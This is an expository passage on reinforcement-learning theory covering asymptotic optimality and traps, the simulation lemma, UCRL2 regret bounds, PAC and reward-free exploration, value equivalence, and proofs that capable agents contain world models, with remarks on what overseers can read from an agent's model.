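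Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this happens far more widely. Let E be any event that shows up in the agent's complete history, such as its own destruction. They call E accessible infinitely often if a program can recognize some situation that recurs infinitely often, and following some computable policy from there for a fixed number of steps causes E with probability above some fixed ε. Otherwise, E becomes inaccessible.

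The theorem is about agents that are strongly optimal in every computable environment. It assumes that there is no way to get near-maximal reward forever in the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under that assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

Most of the proof establishes a lemma that the agent tries everything. If a recognizable situation keeps recurring, then for any computable policy and any number of steps m, the agent follows that policy for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

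Suppose instead that it does so only n times, and start with m = 1. A second environment is identical to the true one until the agent tries the policy for the (n + 1)th time, and then gives the maximum reward of 1 forever. A program can compute this environment, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. But the agent never makes the extra attempt, so its history is the same in both environments. Each time the situation recurs, the best value in the second environment is 1, because one action would bring the maximum reward from then on. The agent's own value stays clearly below 1, by the No Heaven assumption. The gap between the two values therefore never shrinks to zero, which contradicts strong optimality.

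The proof extends to longer runs by induction. If the agent completes m − 1 steps of the policy infinitely often, then it is infinitely often one action away from completing m steps, and the same argument applies.

The theorem now follows. If E is accessible infinitely often, the agent makes infinitely many attempts that each cause E with probability at least ε. The chance that E has not happened after N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this chance is below 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 attempts.

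### Reading the conditions

The agent in this proof can't ignore the possibility that the extra attempt will succeed, even if it thinks success is unlikely, because its guarantee covers every computable environment, including one that rewards exactly that attempt. One of the three authors describes wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never thought it likely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something valuable all his life.

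The No Heaven assumption removes the one good reason to stop exploring. If the left lever gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.5, no hypothesis could predict a higher reward, and the agent could leave the right lever alone. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even when the assumption fails.

An event counts as accessible only if its risk stays above a fixed level. Suppose that, from the second attempt on, the nth attempt at some experiment is fatal with probability 1/n². This risk eventually falls below every positive ε, so death counts as inaccessible, and the agent has an even chance of surviving infinitely many attempts. The theorem is a little weaker for weakly optimal agents because it requires the dangerous situation to come up in a positive fraction of all steps. Such an agent may therefore pass up an opportunity that arises only at steps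 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

Cohen and colleagues leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that actions no longer affect anything. They call an agent incapacitated if it loses all access to its own destruction. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm, so a person with no such means has lost many abilities, though the term would be an odd description of a chess program. For other events, a designer may want the agent to lose access. If someone welds the right lever in place and the agent has no way to free it, the theorem still holds and nobody is hurt, although the agent will try everything it can do to the weld.

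The agent is still optimal, because once the right lever has proved fatal, no policy can do better and the shortfall is 0. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out in 2011 that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because a trap "might contain hidden treasure".

### What it means for trap-free theory

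Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can undo every mistake. Cohen and colleagues think their theorem partly justifies this assumption, since it shows how poor a learner's prospects are without it. They also think the theorem undermines the practical relevance of results that rely on the assumption. An algorithm that wrongly assumes normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse than planned, but one that wrongly assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically, because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe.

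Both parts of this reading seem right. Theorists need the assumption to prove much about optimality, but it doesn't much help an engineer who wants to use the resulting algorithm near a real trap.

### Agents that don't aim so high

Cohen and colleagues write that their results apply to any agent that acts, observes the reward and can't exclude any computable environment in advance. Taken literally, that claim is too broad. AIXI gives every computable environment some weight, yet it is not asymptotically optimal, and in their own example an agent of this kind stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a one-half probability of never giving any reward; otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the very start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent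 tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the agent's probability that it will never give a reward rises to at least 102/103. Another trial then has an expected value of less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable, given what happens to agents that continue.

The theorem applies to agents with a guarantee in every computable environment, and a wide prior doesn't give an agent that guarantee. No real system has the strong form of the guarantee, because no program can be strongly optimal in every computable environment.

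The lever argument, by contrast, applies to any agent, computable or not. Let q be the probability that the agent ever pulls the right-hand lever. Until it does, its experience is the same in G and B, so q is the same in both worlds. In G, q is the chance of finding the better lever, and in B it is the chance of ruin, so no exploration strategy can raise one without raising the other. The agent needs information that doesn't come from its own trials. Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee gets this information by leaving the exploration to a mentor.

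### Optimal behaviour without a world model

All the agents so far learn a model of their environment and plan with it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that an agent can come arbitrarily close to strong optimality without such a model. Its agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts only how much reward will follow each action if it then keeps behaving as it does. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random.

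AIQI learns these predictions as Solomonoff's learner would, by Bayesian averaging over a class of predictors. The agent doesn't know the total reward following an action until many steps later, so AIQI inserts past totals into its history only at widely spaced steps and keeps a separate predictor for each possible position of those steps.

For any tolerance ε, Kim and Lee give settings that, with probability 1, eventually keep AIQI's shortfall at or below ε in every environment of the class. Under their formulas, for ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, AIQI can add up rewards over 917 steps, round each total to one of 10,000 levels, and act at random once in 10,000 steps. The same settings also bring its value in the Bayesian mixture within ε of AIXI's.

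The main assumption, called a grain of truth, is that the class of predictors contains the true distribution of the agent's own future rewards. Those rewards depend on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the predictors, so the condition is circular. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can give consistent answers about machines that consult it. Their method also repairs an earlier optimality proof for Self-AIXI, an agent that models both the environment and itself, provided that random exploration is added to the agent.

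AIQI is no safer at the levers. With the settings above, it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of pulling the right lever at random at each step. In world B, it has a more than 99 per cent chance of ruining itself within 100,000 steps.

AIQI also depends more than AIXI on who produced its data. Hutter proved that AIXI can learn to act optimally from another agent's history if some policy can. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI may fail at this, because it learns the rewards that follow when the other agent keeps choosing the actions, and those rewards may favour a different action from the one that would be best for AIQI.

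Kim and Lee conclude that asymptotic optimality doesn't require an explicit world model, so a proof of good long-run performance doesn't guarantee that the agent contains any predictions of events that people can inspect. Suppose two levers give the same reward, but one of them injures somebody in the next room, in view of the agent's camera. Inq's model would come to predict different images for the two levers, and an overseer could in principle detect the injury from those predictions before the next pull. AIQI would assign both levers the same value. Its predictors may still have to represent a good deal about the world to get that value right, but the theorem doesn't establish how much, or in what form.

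## Regret and PAC bounds in finite environments

Asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how many steps Inq may need before it does well, and no program can run Inq. To get explicit bounds for algorithms that do run, theorists narrow the hypothesis class from all computable environments to finite Markov decision processes, which have S states and A actions. In state s, action a gives an average reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 and leads to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), whatever happened earlier. The agent sees which state it is in, so its world model consists only of estimated tables for r and p. Realizability means that the world really has these states and that its probabilities don't change.

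World B from the lever example is a process of this kind with two states, working and broken, and no action leads from broken back to working.

### From model error to lost value

In a Markov decision process, the value of a policy π satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits it into the next reward and the value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)·V(s′), with a = π(s).

The sum runs over all next states s′. A model with its own tables r̂ and p̂ has a matching equation for V̂, the value that the model predicts for the same policy. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

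V̂ − V = (r̂ − r) + γ Σ (p̂ − p)·V̂ + γ Σ p·(V̂ − V).

Suppose that every estimated reward is within ε_r of the truth, and that for every state and action the errors in the transition probabilities add up to at most ε_p. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and p̂ − p sums to zero, so the second term is at most γ·ε_p/(2(1 − γ)). The third term is an average of the gaps at the next state, so it is at most γ times the largest gap, Δ. Solving for Δ gives the simulation lemma:

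Δ ≤ ε_r/(1 − γ) + γ·ε_p/(2(1 − γ)²).

The agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter to it. Errors in the rewards are multiplied by the horizon, and errors in the transitions by its square.

Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 per step and has a 0.005 probability of breaking permanently at each step. In the model, that probability is 0. The model therefore overestimates the probability that the machine keeps working by 0.005 and underestimates the probability that it breaks by 0.005, so ε_p is 0.01.

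| Discount factor | Value in the model | True value | Lemma's limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 66.9 | 49.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 166.8 | 4,995 |

The same half a percentage point removes 4 per cent of the value at the shortest horizon and 83 per cent at the longest. In the last row, the lemma's bound exceeds the largest possible value, so it rules nothing out.

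The lemma also applies to planning. If every policy's value in the model is within Δ of its value in the world, then the policy with the highest value in the model has a value in the world within 2Δ of the best possible. The factor of 2 arises because the model may overestimate the chosen policy's value by Δ and underestimate the best policy's value by Δ.

A small model error can still reverse an important choice. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip, against 80 for the safe route, but it yields an average of only 99 deliveries, or about 8,900 points, before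 the robot is destroyed. The safe route passes that total after 112 trips. A model that left out the risk from the crowd would be wrong by one percentage point about one action, and the robot would have a 37 per cent chance of making 100 trips through the crowd without encountering the danger.

### UCRL2

The lemma takes the model as given, but a learning algorithm has to choose which data to collect. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, an algorithm that makes this choice by optimism. The paper uses undiscounted rewards and defines regret after T steps as T times the best long-run average reward, minus the reward the agent has collected.

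Their bound depends on the diameter, D. For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages over all pairs. An environment with a finite diameter is communicating, so the agent can undo any move, though this may take up to D steps on average.

UCRL2 counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses the frequencies as its estimate p̂. It then forms a confidence set, which contains every transition table whose total difference from p̂, for each state and action, is at most

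√(14·S·ln(2At/δ)/N).

Here N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, t is the current step, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. A similar interval covers the rewards. With ten states, ten actions and δ = 0.05, an action the agent has tried 10,000 times in a given state during its first million steps still has a margin of about 0.53. The largest possible difference between two distributions is 2.

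Next, the algorithm finds the model in the confidence set that allows the highest average reward, and the best policy for that model. It finds both at once by treating the choice of model as part of the agent's action. For each real action, the planner shifts as much probability as the set allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. The agent follows the resulting policy until the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles, then recalculates the confidence set, model and policy.

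With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret satisfies

regret ≤ 34·D·S·√(A·T·ln(T/δ)) for every T > 1.

The true environment is very likely to be in the confidence set, so the optimistic model predicts at least as much reward as the best policy can earn. The regret is then at most the difference between the predicted reward and what the agent gets. As in the simulation lemma, this difference comes from model errors, but only at the states and actions the agent visits. The diameter D replaces the horizon, because no state can be worth over D more than another. The agent could travel to the better state in at most D steps on average and lose at most 1 unit of reward per step.

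Each visit therefore adds at most about D·√(S/N) to the regret, ignoring constants and logarithms. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is below 2√n, and the T visits are spread over S·A state-action pairs, so the total regret is at most of order D·√S·√(SAT), which simplifies to D·S·√(AT).

The constants are very loose. With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 20, the limit stays above T, the most any agent could lose, for about the first 12 billion steps. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is some environment of the given size and diameter where the expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). In the example above, this lower bound is about 73,000 after 12 billion steps.

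Later proofs brought the two limits closer together. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, prove a regret bound of order √(DΓSAT) for a variant of UCRL2, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow a single action. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) removes the factor Γ, but only for very large T, which in the example with ten states means roughly 10^70 steps or more.

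All these bounds require a finite diameter. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) also assumes one, and studies regret that grows only with the logarithm of T. It shows that the constant multiplying the logarithm need not exceed 16·SA·D³/g², where g is the gap in average reward between the best policies and the rest.

### Counting bad steps

Two older algorithms, E3 (Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, 2002) and R-max (Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, 2002), have PAC bounds. R-max, the simpler of the two, treats any action it has tried too few times as if it led to the maximum reward forever. Its planner therefore keeps choosing plans that lead to unfamiliar actions until none of those plans looks better than using the actions it already knows.

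Jaksch and colleagues summarize the two proofs as showing that, with probability 1 − δ, the average reward comes within ε of the best after a number of steps polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and the time the best policy needs for its average reward to settle. The number of steps grows like 1/ε³, so after T steps the average loss is of order T^(−1/3) and the total loss is of order T^(2/3). After a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

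*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves that PAC bounds and regret bounds are not equivalent guarantees. In the paper's setting, an agent acts in episodes of H steps and starts afresh after each one. Each episode can be thought of as the treatment of one patient, with a loss equal to the shortfall from the best possible treatment plan. A PAC bound limits the number of patients whose loss exceeds ε, and a regret bound limits the sum of all losses.

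A total loss of 100 could mean 100 patients with a loss of 1 each or 10,000 patients with a loss of 0.01 each. An algorithm whose regret grows only like √T can still give the worst treatment infinitely often. If it did so for patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would harm 1,000 of the first million. A PAC algorithm may lose ε/2 on every patient forever. Dann and colleagues point out that many behave this way, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best.

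The two kinds of guarantee can be incompatible. Suppose the first of two treatments works with probability 0.5 + ε, and the second works with probability either 0.5 or 0.5 + 2ε. An algorithm with a finite PAC limit for small enough errors must, with high probability, eventually stop using the second treatment if it is worse. But after an unlucky run of results, the algorithm may also stop using the second treatment when it is better, and then it loses an average of ε per patient forever. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to T. To make expected regret grow more slowly than T, the algorithm has to try both treatments infinitely often, which violates the PAC limit.

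Dann and colleagues propose a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which bounds, with probability 1 − δ, the number of errors larger than ε for every ε simultaneously. An algorithm that meets it with the usual 1/ε² dependence converges to the best policy and has regret of order √T, with the same probability. Their algorithm UBEV meets the criterion by using confidence intervals that hold simultaneously at all times.

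"Unifying PAC and Regret" recommends the Uniform-PAC criterion for high-stakes uses such as healthcare. The criterion rules out an endless series of severe errors but still allows many of them. For ten states, four actions and episodes of 20 steps, the paper's UBEV algorithm has a bound of about 64 million episodes with a loss above 1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Unlike regret bounds, PAC bounds can hold in worlds with traps. In 2013, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Peter Sunehag proved a sample-complexity bound for any finite class of environments, which need not be Markov decision processes. The limit on the number of clearly suboptimal steps grows slightly faster than the number of environments. Some growth is unavoidable, since an agent facing N levers, only one of which gives a reward, may have to try most of them. The theorem covers the class that contains only G and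 B, despite the trap, because the fatal pull counts as just one bad step.

### What low regret requires of the model

A regret bound limits the model's errors only indirectly. UCRL2 loses reward through errors at the states and actions it visits, and it mostly visits those that seem likely to lead to high reward. As Dann and colleagues note, it tries every action in every state infinitely often, because its confidence intervals slowly widen. But it tries poor actions more and more rarely, so its estimates for them can stay rough for a very long time.

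Some researchers recommend leaving the rest of the world out of the model on purpose. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what its planner uses. The planner repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to some function v of the state, replacing it with

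r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)·v(s′), with a = π(s).

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if the Bellman update gives the same result in both, for every policy and function in the set. As the set grows, fewer models are value equivalent to the true one, until only the true model remains.

Requiring agreement for only a few functions can leave much of the model undetermined. With ten states and four actions, describing all the transitions takes 360 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound showing that requiring agreement for three functions and a set of policies that covers all four actions may leave as many as 280 free.

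A weaker condition is enough for perfect planning. The model only has to give every policy its true value. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proves that any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the world. It also proves that if part of the state never affects any policy's value, the model may give that part arbitrary dynamics.

Suppose again that the right lever always gives a reward of 0.9, but that pulling it injures somebody in the next room, in view of the agent's camera. The state now has two parts, the condition of the machine and the condition of the person, and the reward depends only on the first. A model in which nobody ever gets hurt still assigns every policy its true value. An agent that plans with this model pulls the right lever forever with zero regret, and the model is wrong about the one fact an overseer would want to read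 from it. The injuries appear in the agent's data, but value equivalence does not require the learner to represent them.

Real systems use objectives close to this one. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, trains its model to predict quantities such as rewards and values instead of future screens. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on a measure of how far the model is from proper value equivalence. A low value error alone is not evidence that a model predicts injuries. MuZero's model may still contain other information, though, and some theorems recover a world model from the policy of an agent that succeeds at enough different goals.

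### Learning a model for any later reward

An overseer who notices the injuries may want to change the reward, and a model that left out the person would then be useless. The agent would need a model that supports good planning for rewards nobody had specified when it collected the data. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, prove how much data such a model requires. Their agent first explores for a number of episodes without any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly picked by an adversary, and must find a policy within ε of the best without collecting more data.

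For each state and each of the H steps, the algorithm sets the reward to 1 for reaching that state at that step and 0 for everything else, then uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then collects data by running policies chosen at random from all those it has found, and estimates the transition table from the observed frequencies. A planner can combine this table with any reward function.

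The number of exploratory episodes is at most

c·[H⁵·S²·A·ι/ε² + S⁴·A·H⁷·ι³/ε],

where c is a constant and ι is a logarithm. No algorithm can need fewer than about S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case. When the agent knows the reward in advance, about SAH²/ε² episodes are enough. The extra factor of S is the price of generality. For a single known reward, the agent needs one average per state and action, the expected value of the next state, whereas an arbitrary reward may depend on each of the S transition probabilities.

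With ten states, four actions, 20 steps per episode and ε = 0.1, an agent needs about 1.6 million episodes if the reward is known and at least 16 million if it is unknown, ignoring constant factors. Jin and colleagues prove an upper bound for their algorithm of more than 10^14 episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports much smaller upper bounds for two later algorithms, one by Kaufmann and colleagues and another by Ménard and colleagues, whose bound is smaller by a further factor of H. For large S, both bounds still grow like S²A.

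Even this model may be wrong about rare events. The proof ignores any state that no policy reaches with a probability of at least ε/(2SH²) per episode, which is 1 in 80,000 in the example. Ignoring such states is harmless in the theorem because each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so even the worst episode loses at most 20 in reward. If a designer wants one disaster to outweigh a thousand ordinary rewards, the rewards must be rescaled to fit that range, and ε must shrink by a factor of 1,000 to keep the same accuracy on ordinary rewards. Since the number of episodes needed grows like 1/ε² or faster, the agent then needs at least a million times as many.

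Reward-free exploration covers outcomes that a value-equivalent model can miss, but it does so by visiting every dangerous state it can reach. Jin and colleagues prove that if some policy can reach a state and take a given action there with non-negligible probability P, each exploration episode includes that state and action with probability at least P/(2SAH). For an injury that the agent can cause with certainty, that is at least 1 episode in 1,600, or about 10,000 injuries in 16 million episodes. The resulting model would predict the injury accurately, so the planner could avoid it if the reward penalized it.

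### Where the theorems assume safety

Episodes make this kind of exploration possible because the world returns to a starting state after H steps, whatever the agent has done. UCRL2 runs without resets and instead assumes a finite diameter, which, like resets, rules out traps.

Strictly defined, ergodicity is a stronger condition than a finite diameter. In the textbook definition that Baumann and colleagues give, every fixed policy must eventually lead the agent into the same set of recurring states. An environment is communicating as long as, for any state the agent leaves, some policy can get it back.

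An optimistic algorithm can fail when the diameter is infinite, even if the world contains no danger. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of a simulated taxi with 500 states, 100 of which the taxi can never reach. The paper tests the UCRL algorithm, which assumes that an unvisited state may give the maximum reward, so it keeps trying to reach those 100 states and loses reward at a constant rate forever.

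The TUCRL algorithm ignores possible transitions from a state to unvisited states once it has tried an action there more than √(t/SA) times without seeing one, where t is the number of steps so far, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With ten states and ten actions, the threshold is 100 tries after a million steps. Because the threshold rises over time, the algorithm periodically includes those transitions again. Its regret grows like √T, with the diameter of the reachable part of the environment in place of D.

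Fruit and colleagues present TUCRL as an algorithm for any finite Markov decision process, but their theorem assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. They say this assumption is fairly common in practice because all environments with resets satisfy it. World B doesn't satisfy it, because the agent can move from the working state to the broken state but can't get back.

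The assumption would hold again if somebody repaired the machine in 1,000 steps on average. World B would then have a diameter of about 1,000, and the UCRL2 bound would apply. The bound would be a thousand times larger than with a repair time of one step, although the agent would lose only about 500 in reward from one breakdown. Kosoy objects to such bounds because the worst mistake the agent could make determines the whole guarantee, however rarely it comes up.

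A reset also restores only what the designer can put back, so repairing the machine does not undo harm to people nearby. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) gives more weight to the drawbacks of resets than most of the theory does. It treats resets as actions that the agent has to choose, and measures how safely the agent learns by the number of resets it uses.

### Traps and sublinear regret

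Without repairs or other help, no algorithm can make the regret bound hold in the two-lever example. As before, q is the probability that the agent ever pulls the right lever, and this probability is the same in both worlds.

Compared with the best policy from the start, an agent that never pulls right loses 0.4 at every step in G, and one that has pulled right loses 0.5 at every later step in B. The long-run average losses are therefore

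at least 0.4·(1 − q) in G, and 0.5·q in B.

For regret to be sublinear, so that the average loss tends to zero, q would have to be 1 in G and 0 in B. The single q for both worlds that minimizes the larger average loss is 4/9, and that loss stays at about 0.22 per step forever.

Averaging over a prior doesn't help. If the prior gives G a probability of p, the average loss is at least

0.4·p·(1 − q) + 0.5·(1 − p)·q,

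and no choice of q can bring this below the smaller of 0.4p and 0.5(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the minimum is 0.2 per step, from always pulling left. The two terms are equal at p = 5/9, which is exactly where the Bayesian planner switches from never pulling the right lever to pulling it at once. That planner already has the lowest average loss available, and the loss is still not close to zero.

Kosoy states that a prior containing traps is typically unlearnable, meaning that no algorithm's per-step regret, averaged over the prior, tends to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. Without traps, a more patient agent can explore more, because the reward it loses by exploring becomes small relative to the reward it will gain later. A trap takes away all of that later reward, so the loss grows in step with the agent's patience.

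An optimistic agent does particularly badly here. At the start, UCRL2's confidence set allows any outcome for the right lever, including the maximum reward forever, and R-max assumes the lever gives that maximum. Either algorithm would soon break the machine in world B. Optimism works in a communicating environment because the agent can recover from an action that turns out worse than expected and use what it learned.

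Kosoy notes that some priors with traps are still learnable, because the agent can study its environment in a predictably safe way. Suppose that the agent could spend one step reading a correct label showing whether the right lever is safe. It would give up at most 0.9 and then act perfectly in either world, so the average loss would tend to zero even though B still contains a trap. But deciding whether a given prior allows such safe learning is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. Regret bounds for agents with a mentor rely on the mentor for the missing information.

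## Proofs that competent agents must contain a world model

An agent that serves one fixed reward can plan perfectly with a model that leaves out anything that doesn't affect that reward, such as an injured person next door. The model can leave out less if the agent has to pursue many different goals, because almost any fact about the world matters to some goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this observation by proving that if an agent succeeds at a wide range of goals, anyone who can query its policy can work out how its environment behaves.

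In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a similar claim, known as the good regulator theorem, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. That policy may take the same action in every state, so a regulator could count as a model of the system without responding to its state.

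### The theorem

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward, with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It is given a goal made up of sub-goals to achieve in order, each immediately, at the next step or eventually. A cleaning robot's goal might be to reach the kitchen eventually and switch on the dishwasher at the next step. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

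The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any policy could have. If the agent's policy is deterministic and n is greater than 1, an observer can compute from the policy alone an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

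The theorem applies to any design, including agents trained without an explicit model. The error shrinks as n grows for any δ below 1, so even an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success must encode an accurate model if it maintains that level for deep enough goals.

### Reading probabilities from choices

To learn the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′, the observer in the proof gives the agent an either-or goal. The agent must either press button A first and then make the transition happen at most k times in m tries, or press button B first and then make it happen more than k times. The agent can always get back to s for another try, and its route there doesn't change the odds, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The first action therefore indicates whether the agent expects p to be low or high.

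The observer repeats the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A perfect agent bets on "more than k" at first and switches when k reaches the median number of successes, which differs from mp by at most 1. Dividing the switching point by m gives an estimate of p. If p is 0.3 and there are 50 tries, the agent switches at k = 15.

An imperfect agent can switch too early or too late, but only where the two bets have similar chances. If X is the number of successes and k* the switching point, then P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By Chebyshev's inequality, k* is therefore within √[mp(1 − p)/(1 − δ)] of mp. Each try takes two sub-goals, so m tries need a depth of 2m + 1, and dividing the bound by m gives the theorem. In the example, an agent with δ = 0.1 must still switch at exactly 15, because the wrong bet at k = 14 would win only 45 per cent of the time instead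 of 55.

This procedure fails for an agent whose only goals concern the next step. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, but not how likely. If two levers turn on a light with the same probability, either lever is optimal, whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99. Richens and colleagues use a case like this to prove that the policy of an optimal agent with only immediate goals puts no limit on what the transition probabilities could be.

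### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of data, and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. For the agents with the most data, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 from depth 200 onwards. For those with the least, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. The errors probably level off because deeper goals can't reveal more than the agent has learned, and even 10,000 steps include an average of only 100 tries at each action in each state.

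Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no limit on the error. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents became competent at deeper goals, which suggests that good average performance is enough. But these agents had learned explicit models and planned with them, although the procedure used only their policies. The experiment therefore tests whether an observer can extract a model that exists, not whether an agent trained without one acquires one.

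Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for average performance, which also allows the agent to choose at random. One form of the bound is

average error ≤ 1.73/√m + 1.5·δ̄,

plus terms of order 1/m, where δ̄ is the average failure rate over the bets. The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so an average failure rate of 1 per cent leaves room for an average error of 0.015 however many tries the goals involve. An average can also hide one large error. The experiment's environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An average error of 0.001 over all of them is compatible with a model that is completely wrong about what one action does in one state.

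### A one-in-a-thousand accident

Suppose an action causes an accident with probability 0.001. For goals of depth 101 and δ = 0.1, Richens and colleagues' bound is

√[2 × 0.001 × 0.999/(100 × 0.9)] ≈ 0.0047.

This is almost five times the probability itself, so the bound allows an estimate of zero. To bring the bound down to 0.001, the agent must handle goals of depth 2,221, which involve 1,110 tries, and even then an estimate of zero is right at the limit.

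In 50 tries there is a 95 per cent chance of no accident, so a perfect agent bets on "at most k" for every k. An agent that treats the accident as impossible makes the same bets. A perfect agent first bets differently at 693 tries, when at least one accident becomes more likely than not, and an agent with δ = 0.1 can keep betting as if the accident were impossible up to 746 tries. Richens and colleagues accept that, at any finite depth, there can be rare transitions that the agent doesn't have to learn.

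But the theorem's premise covers many more goals than these bets. Suppose the environment also contains a fair coin. One goal of depth 23 requires the agent to commit, with its first action, to either causing the accident on the first try or tossing eleven heads in a row. The chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,048, so an agent with δ = 0.1 has to choose the accident. If it considered accidents impossible, it would choose the coin. An agent that met the premise in full would therefore know a good deal about the accident, but confirming that it met the premise would require testing how well it causes accidents. Nayebi makes the more general point that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

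Nayebi also studies environments in which the agent can't see the full state. Even-odds bets may then show only whether a probability is above or below one half, so the observer has to offer bets at many different odds. With K evenly spaced odds, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). This bound guarantees a typical error of 0.001 only if the average failure rate δ̄ is below one in two million.

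The accident must also be reversible, because the proof requires the agent to return to the same state for every try. The theorem therefore doesn't cover traps such as the right lever in world B.

### When the environment changes

A model that works for every goal in one environment may be useless after the environment changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that keeps its regret low across a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever the agent's design or training.

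Predicting the effects of interference requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed environment. Suppose a boiler's pressure is high whenever a certain valve is open, and the two always change in the same time step. The transition probabilities are the same whether high pressure opens the valve or the open valve raises the pressure. If someone jams the valve shut, the pressure stays dangerously high in the first case and drops in the second. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in the unaltered environment without knowing which causes which. The causal theorem rules out this ignorance by assuming that the agent already does well after many kinds of interference, which a designer would find hard to verify in advance.

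Even exact transition probabilities can't answer some questions about harm. Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers, and each injures a bystander half the time. These probabilities are the same whether an injured bystander would also have been hurt by the other lever or would have been safe. Nayebi proves that transition probabilities can't in general determine such counterfactuals, so an investigator needs further assumptions to tell whether a different choice would have prevented the injury.

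### What the agent has to remember

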